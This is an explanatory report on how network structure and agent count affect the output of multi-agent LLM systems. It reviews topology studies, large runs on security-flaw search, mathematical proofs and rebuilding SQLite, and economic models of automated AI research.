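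## How the communication network affects a group's results

The four agents in the hidden-profile test could all read one another's messages. In a much larger group, no agent can read everything the others write, so someone has to decide whose messages each agent receives.

### Links and path lengths

Topologies differ mainly in the number of links, which determines how much the agents have to read, and in path length. Path length is the number of links a message crosses between two agents, and it determines how often other agents have to pass the message on. The table gives both quantities for ten agents, one of which is the hub in the star.

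| Topology | Links | Average path length | Longest path | Most links at one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 3.7 | 9 | 2 |
| Tree (two branches at each fork) | 9 | 2.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Star | 9 | 1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Irregular (a ring with two shortcuts) | 12 | 2.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 45 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The chain, the tree and the star all have nine links, but messages travel much further in a chain. If each agent that relays a message keeps 90% of the details, a message sent from one end of the chain to the other arrives with 43% of its details. A message between two workers in the star keeps 90%, but the hub has to read reports from all nine other agents.

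Irregular networks are a compromise between short paths and few links per agent. A plain ring of ten agents has an average path length of 2.8, and the two shortcuts in this example reduce it to 2.1 without giving any agent more than three links. Network scientists use the term "small world" for a network with mostly local links and a few shortcuts.

### Changing the path length but not the number of links

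*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) isolated path length by comparing eight networks of 16 agents. Every agent had three neighbours, but the average path length ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 across the networks. The agents searched for the highest point on a hidden map of 101 by 101 cells. In each of 15 rounds, each agent picked a cell, learned its value, and saw what its neighbours had picked and earned. Human groups played the same game in 2012 and earned more in networks with shorter paths.

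At first, path length made no significant difference to the agents' earnings. With no instruction about the first move, the agents tended to start at the centre of the map, so they had little to learn from one another. When He and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to pick its first cell at random, shorter paths did raise earnings, but the added sentence had more than three times as large an effect as the difference between the eight networks. Agents can share only what at least one of them has found, and copies of one model tend to look in the same place.

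Agents in a sparse network take longer to conform, but a longer discussion can make their answers as similar as those in a denser network. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in debates over questions with right answers, the similarity of the agents' answers depends on the number of peers each agent hears from, multiplied by the number of rounds. Listening to two peers for six rounds therefore has about the same effect as listening to six peers for two rounds.

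### Agreeing with neighbours and agreeing with everyone

Path length matters more when the whole group has to agree. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave coordination puzzles to groups of 4 to 100 agents that could message only their direct neighbours. In one puzzle, each agent had to choose a different colour from its neighbours. Sparse networks worked well for this puzzle, with 100 agents succeeding 98% of the time in a small-world network and 97% of the time in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

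In another puzzle, all the agents had to settle on the same value. Only fully connected groups did this consistently, and they needed three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, the fully connected group used 2.6 million tokens, while the small-world group, which had fewer links, used 10.7 million and failed. Orogat and colleagues allowed each network twice as many rounds as there are links between its two most distant agents, plus one. That is 3 rounds for a fully connected group and would be 199 for a chain of 100 agents.

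Full connection worked poorly on other puzzles. When agents had to pair off, 50 fully connected agents had a success rate of 24%, compared with 68% in the network with hubs. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of communication, because an agent's neighbours are also the ones it has to pair with or differ from, so changing the network changes the puzzle. The group also produces a single solution to each puzzle, so adding agents requires more coordination without increasing output.

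### The claim of a collaborative scaling law

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic in an early paper, *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, first released in 2024. They reported that more than a thousand agents could work together effectively and that performance followed a "collaborative scaling law".

The system arranges copies of GPT-3.5 in a directed acyclic graph, a network in which work flows one way and never returns to an agent that has already handled it. Each node is an agent that writes or revises the work. Each link has a critic agent that reviews the work and requests changes before the next node revises it. Agents pass on only the latest version, not the discussion that produced it, so the amount of text an agent has to read grows in proportion to the number of nodes rather than to its square.

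The count of more than a thousand agents includes the critics, one for each link between nodes. The largest networks had 64 nodes. A fully connected network of that size has 2,016 links and therefore 2,080 agents, but a chain of 64 nodes has only 127 agents.

Qian and colleagues first compared shapes using networks of about four nodes. They averaged quality over multiple-choice questions, short programs, whole software projects and a writing task:

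| Structure | Average quality | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Star | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Chain | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Tree | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| One model reasoning step by step | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The irregular networks scored highest on average and took about half as long as the fully connected ones. Qian and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which bring distant agents closer without overloading any of them. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks of people and AI, agrees with this interpretation. But a fully connected network of four nodes has only six links, and an irregular one lacks just a few of them, so the result is weak evidence that irregular networks are better in general. The task made a much larger difference, since the tree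 was among the worst structures for multiple-choice questions and the best for writing.

The direction of the links mattered too. Networks in which one agent passes work to several others did better than the same networks with the links reversed. Revising one draft seems easier for these models than merging several.

### Why logistic growth is not lasting superlinear growth

Qian and colleagues then increased the networks from 1 to 64 nodes. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, which they describe with a logistic curve. With N as the number of nodes, the curve is:

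Q = δ + γ / (1 + (M/N)^s)

Here δ is the starting level, γ is the largest possible gain, M is the number of nodes at which half of that gain has arrived, and s sets how steep the curve is. (The paper writes the same curve with logarithms and uses β for the steepness.) At any point, the exponent with which the gain grows is s multiplied by the share of the gain still to come. The table shows this for invented values of s = 2 and M = 10:

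| Nodes | Share of the possible gain | Exponent at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02 |

A test of only one to five nodes would show strongly superlinear gains, while a test starting at 20 nodes would show almost none. The curve has a maximum, so the early steepness can't continue. The exponents in the table also apply only to the gain above the starting level. Total quality grows far more slowly. If one model scores 0.58 and 64 nodes reached a perfect score of 1, the exponent for total quality would be 0.13.

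Most of the networks levelled off at about a hundred agents, and Qian and colleagues recommend around 16 nodes. Their explanation is that small networks of critics raise only common objections. Adding critics brings out rarer ones, but as with repeated attempts at a problem, each addition is less likely to produce something new. Part of the measured gain may also come from length, since the output became 7.5 times longer between 1 and 16 nodes and some of the quality measures give longer work higher scores.

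### Which tasks gain from which topology

Kim and colleagues tested topologies with newer models on tasks that require tools and many steps. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, testing each model as a single agent and in the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid designs. All designs had the same prompts, tools and limit on total reasoning steps.

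| Task | Score of one agent | Change with separate agents | Change with a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to a single agent's score. Decentralised groups, where every agent could communicate with every other, did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). No group design beat a single agent at software repair or crafting. The average change across all tasks and group designs was −0.3%, so the large gain in finance and the large loss in crafting roughly cancel out.

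Logs of the runs suggest why. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. In a star network, the orchestrator divided these steps among three agents. One looked up the recipe while another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and they used up their shared budget on messages about this three-step job. A financial question is easier to divide, because one agent can read the news while others study company filings and operations, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings.

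Kim and colleagues use the logs to estimate error amplification, which is how much extra work errors cause relative to a single agent. The factor is 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for decentralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for the star. They attribute the star's lower figure to the orchestrator, which checks results before it combines them.

Going by their success rates, separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, not 17 times as often, as these factors might suggest. Once the statistical model accounts for the other features of each design, error amplification has no significant effect on success. The ranking supports having someone check the work, but the size of the factors is a poor guide to results.

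Kim and colleagues also ran a small test of group size, varying the number of agents from one to nine in centralised and decentralised groups running two Google models. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised group peaked with fewer agents, and the centralised group gained little beyond five. In the study's main comparison, which has at most four agents, the number of agents had no significant effect.

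By contrast, the number of reasoning turns grew quickly, roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. From this, Kim and colleagues predict 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. The exponent combines the effects of group size and communication network, since groups of three used 11 turns when the agents worked separately and 26 when they could all communicate. No other quantity in the study grew faster than the number of agents, and turns measure the computation a group uses rather than its output.

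### From 64 to 256 agents

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. The study compares a coordinator that assigns all the roles with three arrangements in which agents choose their own. In the sequential arrangement, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then picks a role or sits out. In the broadcast arrangement, agents first announce what they intend to do. In the shared arrangement, they all decide at once, guided only by a record of earlier tasks.

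With eight agents, the sequential arrangement scored 0.72 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.64 for the coordinator, 0.51 for broadcast and 0.50 for shared. In tests with 16 agents on each of three stronger models, it also scored higher than the coordinator. Dochkina argues that finished work is more useful to the next agent than intentions, which may change, or a plan that depends on one agent's judgement. However, the sequential arrangement is slower because each agent has to wait for all the earlier ones.

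Groups of 256 agents did no better than groups of 64. Quality was 0.967 and 0.964 respectively, a difference well within chance. In the groups of 256, about 45% of the agents did not take part because they judged that they had nothing to add. These groups still cost 4.6 times as much as groups of 64, so cost grew slightly faster than the number of agents, with an exponent of 1.10. The exponent for quality was close to zero.

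This result is weaker evidence about large groups than it seems, because the test used the simplest tasks in the study, each within a single field. Groups of 64 agents had already scored close to the maximum of 1, so adding 192 more could barely raise the score. Groups of 32 and 64 agents scored about 0.61 on the hardest tasks, which involve conflicting interests and incomplete information. A larger group could have scored higher on those tasks, but the test with 256 agents didn't include them. The tasks were also artificial, and language models graded all the answers.

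### ANet Patu-1 and the claim of exponential value

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) claim in *ANet Patu-1* that connection itself has a scaling law, and that the value of a well-organised network of N agents grows as 2^N, much faster than the N² of Metcalfe's law. Their claim follows Reed's law, which values a network by the number of groups its members could form. Ten agents could form about a thousand groups, and 20 could form about a million.

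ANet Patu-1, a protocol by Yuan and colleagues, lets agents bid for parts of a task, form groups around them, and regroup after every round. The experiments scored collaboration protocols that agents had designed, so they did not measure how much work a network gets done. The score, from 0 to 1, rates a design on six properties that the researchers had derived from their own theory. How value grows with size has the largest weight, 30%, and a design gets full marks on this property if it lets agents form subgroups.

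The networks had between one and ten agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, but each had instructions to think from the viewpoint of a different discipline. A single agent scored 0.30, and a network of six reached the maximum of 1. Designs from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, averaged 0.54 and did not improve with more copies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a diverse group of weak agents overtakes identical copies of a strong one at about three agents.

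The instructions explain much of this result. One agent had to compare agent networks with the laws of internet value, and another had to look for flaws in voting and central coordination. Together, the ten agents' instructions cover all six properties that raise the score, while the stronger model received only general instructions. Adding agents therefore added those properties. Even so, the score's rise from 0.30 with one agent to 1 with six gives an exponent of 0.67, which is sublinear.

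The theory does not support exponential growth either. In the formula that Yuan and colleagues give for a single group, value rises with size at first, then falls as conflict and coordination overhead outweigh the gains from adding agents, so every task has a best group size. If that size is five, 100 agents form 20 groups and 200 agents form 40, so total value grows in proportion to the number of agents. 2^N is the number of possible groups of N agents, but an agent can't work in all of its possible groups at once.

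Yuan and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. The first two of the paper's four authors belong to an organisation called Agent Network Research, and the paper introduces the protocol and also defines the score on which the protocol gets full marks.

### Open societies of agents

MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million accounts, is a place to test whether connection creates value by itself. Its agents post, comment and vote without assigned tasks. For the *Superminds Test*, Li and colleagues placed their own agents on the platform, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of problem.

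The hardest were 2,158 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Only 35 of these questions received any comments. Discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of all the questions, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. Most of that gap is due to the lack of comments, so the 35 questions that received them are a fairer test. On those, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, compared with 14% and 20% for the two models working alone.

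The second problem was simple arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread over several comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no replies from other agents, although 11 of the 12 agents that attempted an answer got it right. The third problem only required agents to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Most of these posts also received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly. Across the platform, Li and colleagues found that even the most popular posts rarely led to more than one round of replies.

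In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour on the platform but offer a more ambitious explanation. They analysed records of 174,458 active agents and found that 93.5% of posts received no replies. A few very active accounts dominated the discussions that did occur. On a measure of how equally active the members of each discussion are, where 1 means perfect equality, MoltBook scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit and 0.69 for face-to-face contact at a scientific conference. Lu and colleagues call this "topological collapse" because what looks like a group discussion is structured like a star, with one broadcaster and many spectators.

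They argue that this structure, and not the ability of the agents, prevents collective behaviour. Their simulations, which measured how a social norm spreads among 100 simple programs, are weak support for that. When 5% of the programs started with the norm, it spread to 91% if they met in pairs, but to only 2% if they met in groups of three. When 15% started with it, it reached 97% in groups of three. Groups therefore made adoption more sudden, and much less likely when few programs started with the norm. This follows largely from the rules, under which a program in a group adopted the norm only if most of the others had.

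Lu and colleagues also ran experiments with 22 language models. The discussions had the same structure for every model, as expected, since the researchers had decided who talked to whom. But the share of agents that adopted the norm ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, so ability and training matter as well. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the adoption of norms, not the quality of work, and that they can't separate the effect of the platform's design from the behaviour of its agents because they studied only one platform.

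Most posts on MoltBook lead to no contact between agents, so having many agents is not enough to make them interact. However, MoltBook's agents have no common goal and nothing to gain from answering a stranger's question, so their silence is weak evidence about how a team with a shared task would behave.

### Output per agent

The best network depends on how the work can be divided and what information each agent needs. A star network worked best for financial analysis, where agents can research separate topics and one of them can combine the findings. Open discussion gave small gains on web research and office tasks. Connecting every agent to every other was the only reliable way to get a large group to agree on one value, but sparse networks were enough when agents had to coordinate only with their neighbours. On Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the last, every group did worse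 than a single agent.

None of these studies found a structure in which output per agent rises as the group grows. Quality levelled off in Qian and colleagues' networks, peaked at seven agents or fewer in some of Kim and colleagues' groups, and did not change between 64 and 256 agents in Dochkina's. But these experiments scored quality on a scale with a maximum, so they could hardly have detected output growing faster than the number of agents.

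## Runs with dozens to thousands of agents

The largest reported runs avoid the ceiling on percentage scores, because their developers counted the software flaws that agents found or waited for a finished proof. But no developer changed only the number of agents in any of the five runs below. Dates are publication dates.

| Run | Agents | Duration | Tokens written | Means of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
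| Search for software flaws (August 2026) | 45 | not given | 27 million | shared forum |
| Euler equations (September 2026) | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not given | messages within the group |
| Navier–Stokes equations (September 2026) | about 10,000 | 88 hours | about 130 billion | messages within each group |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion | shared graph of statements |
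| Fermat's Last Theorem (November 2026) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | shared database |

### Searching for flaws in software

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned a section of the code.

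With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 and used 6.5 million. The group therefore found nearly 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. Putting tokens in place of agents in the formula for two observations gives:

ln(266/21) / ln(27/6.5) = 2.54 / 1.42 = 1.78

The exponent of about 1.8 comes from comparing two different methods, each at a single size, so it does not show how either method grows. If one method did grow at that rate, doubling its token budget would multiply the number of flaws by 3.4, and its exponent would be far above that of any city. The calculation also cannot show growth with the number of agents, because Anthropic does not state how many independent agents it used.

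The number of flaws the group found grew roughly in proportion to the tokens it used, which suggests an exponent of 1. At that rate, it would have found about 64 flaws after 6.5 million tokens, three times as many as the independent agents found with the same budget. The apparent exponent of 1.8 comes from attributing this threefold difference between the methods to the larger budget.

Part of the threefold difference comes from where the agents were allowed to look. Anthropic told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project, while the group could search anywhere and chose places where flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories. Anthropic says the two methods "seem comparable" in tokens per flaw within those directories.

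The published totals are a little more favourable to the group than that:

| | Flaws | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |
| Group, all finds | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
| Group, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | 203,000 |

The last row counts all the tokens the group used, including those used outside the core directories, and the group still needs about a third fewer tokens per flaw. The apparent exponent falls to 1.30. If the group used half of its tokens on other directories, its advantage within the core would again be threefold.

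Chance could just barely explain the smaller gap. At the rate in the last row, 6.5 million tokens would have produced 32 flaws instead of 21, and a count of 21 is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from 13 to 32. With counts this small, it is defensible to read the results either as "comparable" or as showing a modest benefit from communication.

The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If both methods had found flaws at random from the same set in the core directories, that set would have contained about 230 flaws, about 90 of them still undiscovered. Some flaws are harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher. The group was still finding flaws at a steady rate, which is consistent with many remaining.

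The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Specialisation is one of the few ways output per agent could rise with group size, but we can't tell from a run with 45 agents whether 90 would specialise more usefully. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

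### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

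The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then its newest public model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

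OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

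The researchers steered the work at several points. They first assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

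They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

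According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his unpublished progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, or by 10,000 agents that could not communicate, so we don't know how much the number of agents contributed. If each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the proof alone, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 separate agents would succeed. The published figures also fit the possibility that no agent could have found the proof without the insights of others, in which case separate agents would have failed no matter how many there were.

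The Euler result can't be used as a second data point to estimate an exponent either. Nearly 100 agents solved one problem and about 10,000 solved another, so counting solved problems gives an exponent of roughly zero. That number is meaningless because Navier–Stokes is the harder problem and the agents working on it already had the Euler solution. There is also a selection effect, because the researchers concentrated their agents on the problem that looked most promising, and more than half of the tokens went to other problems.

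The agents in the Navier–Stokes work sent 2.7 million messages, an average of about 270 per agent, or three an hour. An agent wrote roughly 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, and if every message had gone to one recipient, the messages could have linked at most about 5% of them. The number of useful contacts per agent depends on how many agents read each message, which OpenAI does not report. Still, the agents seem to have worked alone for long stretches, as one would expect in a group this large if each agent can read only a limited amount.

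### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026, two teams of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they wrote it in Lean in enough detail for a computer to check. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. One team had dozens of agents and the other had 1,000, so comparing them looks like a natural test of the effect of group size.

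The smaller team worked for 11 days in August, and Anthropic published its proof in September. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about six billion tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

The work succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can see which statements are ready to prove. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia, adds that contributors can search existing theorems in ordinary language and reuse them. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem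 in Lean* reports that these checks caught several false statements early. People wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally commented on priorities.

The team proved theorems faster as the run went on. It passed 10,000 on the sixth day and finished with about 30,300, so it proved around two-thirds of them in the second half. The growing library of results may have made later theorems easier to prove. But theorems vary in difficulty, and one team's speedup over time doesn't show how output changes with the number of agents.

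*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the larger team, in which one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. It didn't have Prove2Me, and no researcher directed it. The agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and each ran in its own monitored sandbox without internet access. The only outside messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead of the time remaining.

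Some of the problems with larger teams came from hardware limits, not from how well the agents cooperated. When the researchers ran teams of 100 agents on one machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Using separate machines solved that problem, but the agents then had to share their work through the database.

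The larger team finished 9.2 times as fast as the earlier one. If "dozens" means 50 agents, the larger team had 20 times as many, and speed grew as team size to the power of 0.74 (ln 9.2 / ln 20). Speed would have grown faster than team size only if the earlier team had more than about 109 agents.

Even 0.74 doesn't measure the effect of numbers, because so much else changed:

- The larger team ran on a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.
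- It received 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the earlier proof, along with 59 milestones to prove on the way to the theorem and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The earlier team started with only the goal and public libraries of formal mathematics.
- It worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher's comments on priorities, which probably slowed it down.

If the newer model and the extra material would have made the original team of 50 three times as fast, and the loss of Prove2Me made no difference, then the larger number of agents would account for a 3.1-fold speed-up, which gives an exponent of 0.37. Under other assumptions the exponent could be higher than 0.74, and the two runs are not enough to determine which assumptions are right.

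The result also depends on what counts as output. The larger team wrote about 65,000 lines of Lean per hour and the smaller one about 49,000, which gives an exponent of only 0.09. But a shorter proof of the same theorem is usually better, so lines of code are a poor measure of what the team achieved.

The number of agents working at once is also uncertain. Assuming again that the smaller team had 50 agents, each wrote about 450,000 tokens an hour, compared with about 70,000 for each of the larger team's 1,000 agents. Many of the 1,000 may have spent much of the run waiting for a task or for Lean to check a file. If so, well under 1,000 were working at any moment.

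The November run still shows that 1,000 agents can finish a long and highly interdependent job with ordinary tools, which is notable after the early failures. The run was also cheap. Its two billion output tokens would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting the text that the agents read.

*Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) describes a longer run with the same model, in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. They produced an operating system that starts on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and windows. There is no result from a smaller team to compare it with.

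### The same models with better coordination

The software company Cursor held more things constant when it compared an old and a new way of coordinating large groups of agents (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Both used the same models and had the same time limit for the same task. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the tests Cursor used to grade the result.

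In both versions, planner agents divide the job and worker agents carry out the pieces. The new version prevents two planners from deciding the same question, sends conflicting edits to a neutral agent, and breaks up files that too many agents try to change. After four hours, groups using the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, while groups using the old version passed 11% to 77%.

The difference between the old and new coordination was sharpest with Grok 4.5. Under the old coordination, its agents saved changes about 70 times as fast as under the new one, but most of that activity was wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 conflicting edits, and 1,173 agents touched a single file. Lin paused the run before the two-hour mark. Under the new coordination, the agents had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

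Coordination can therefore change output greatly at a given scale, and an exponent measured with the old system would have been a poor guide to the new one. Lin suspects that large groups help less by working in parallel than by letting each agent keep only a small part of the job in its context. Cursor did not test this directly. It did run two of the models alone, but graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

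### Faster answers for more tokens

Smaller commercial systems have been compared with single agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives figures for Anthropic's 2025 research system, in which several agents search for information in parallel. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test and used 3.75 times as many tokens, or 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The score therefore grew as the number of tokens to the power of 0.49, although this exponent may be low because the test has a maximum score. Parallel searches cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

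Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to split up tasks and hand them to a swarm of subagents. In Moonshot's results, which Doubleword cites, the swarm answered 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The speed-up would exceed the number of agents only if the swarm had four or fewer.

### An experiment that would settle the question

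A controlled version of the vulnerability search could measure the exponent. It would use one unchanging model, the same tools and the same projects for every group, with groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Each agent would get the same number of tokens. At every size above one, the researchers would compare three arrangements:

- agents that communicate freely
- agents that work alone and search wherever they like
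- agents that work alone on sections of the code assigned by a program

All three would be free to cover the same directories, and the same arbiter would remove duplicates and reject false reports. The assigned sections would separate the benefit of dividing the work from that of communicating. An exponent clearly above 1 for the communicating groups would show superlinear returns on this task, but a constant percentage lead over the separate agents would not.

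The projects would have to contain far more flaws than the largest group could find, or the easy flaws would run out and lower the exponent. At the rate of Anthropic's 45 agents, 1,000 agents would find nearly 6,000 flaws, so the test would need several hundred projects instead of 15. Single agents would find only a handful each, so the researchers would have to repeat the small runs many times to get a reliable average.

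Testing group sizes across a thousandfold range would measure the exponent much more precisely than any existing experiment with agents. By Barthelemy's formula, a 10% error in the largest group's output would change the exponent by only 0.014. The experiment is also feasible. If each agent used 600,000 tokens, the average in Anthropic's search, one pass through all the sizes and arrangements would take about two billion tokens, roughly as many as the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took.

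The answer would apply to work that agents can do side by side. For a job with many dependent parts, such as rebuilding SQLite, researchers would need a separate experiment to measure how long groups of each size took to pass the same share of the tests.

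## What returns to more agents imply for the pace of AI research

Economists who forecast technological progress already rely on an exponent much like β. In their standard model, more researchers speed up progress, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−d)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it could be the amount of useful work a given set of chips can do. L is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and d measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If d is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in the technology halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

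The exponent λ is the value of β for research, where output is the growth rate at a given level of technology. Superlinear returns would put λ above 1, but duplicated ideas usually put it below 1. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling everything a factory uses at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same things twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of a paper are worth no more than one. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

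Suppose a laboratory replaces 100 researchers with 10,000 equally able agents. Progress becomes 100 times as fast if λ = 1 and 10 times as fast if λ = 0.5. If ideas didn't get harder to find, ten years of progress would take about five weeks at λ = 1 and a year at λ = 0.5. But they do, so the speedup fades as the technology improves. With d = 0.5 and no further agents, the growth rate returns to its old level once the technology has improved 10,000-fold (at λ = 1) or 100-fold (at λ = 0.5).

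### When automated research speeds itself up

Better software lets more agents run on the same chips, so the number of agents can grow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. In the equation, L then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−d). Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than d, but progress slows down if λ is smaller, even with all the research automated.

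λ and d are hard to measure separately, but history gives their ratio. When technology has grown at a steady rate, the increase in researchers must have just offset the increase in difficulty, so λ/d equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between an estimate of eight months for training language models and one of about four months for the cost of running them. Research effort has probably grown more slowly than that, which would put λ/d above 1. Forethought concludes that the first fully automated systems could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, without any new chips.

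But the historical ratio describes human researchers, and agents may have a different λ. Suppose research effort has doubled every year, so that λ/d is 2, with λ at 0.6 for people and d at 0.3. If λ were only 0.2 for agents, their ratio would be 0.67 and progress would slow.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for agents (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). A group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as much as the single agent, and because they work in parallel, the group could finish in about half the time. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. He had hoped for a lower value, because a lower λ would have made an intelligence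 explosion less likely.

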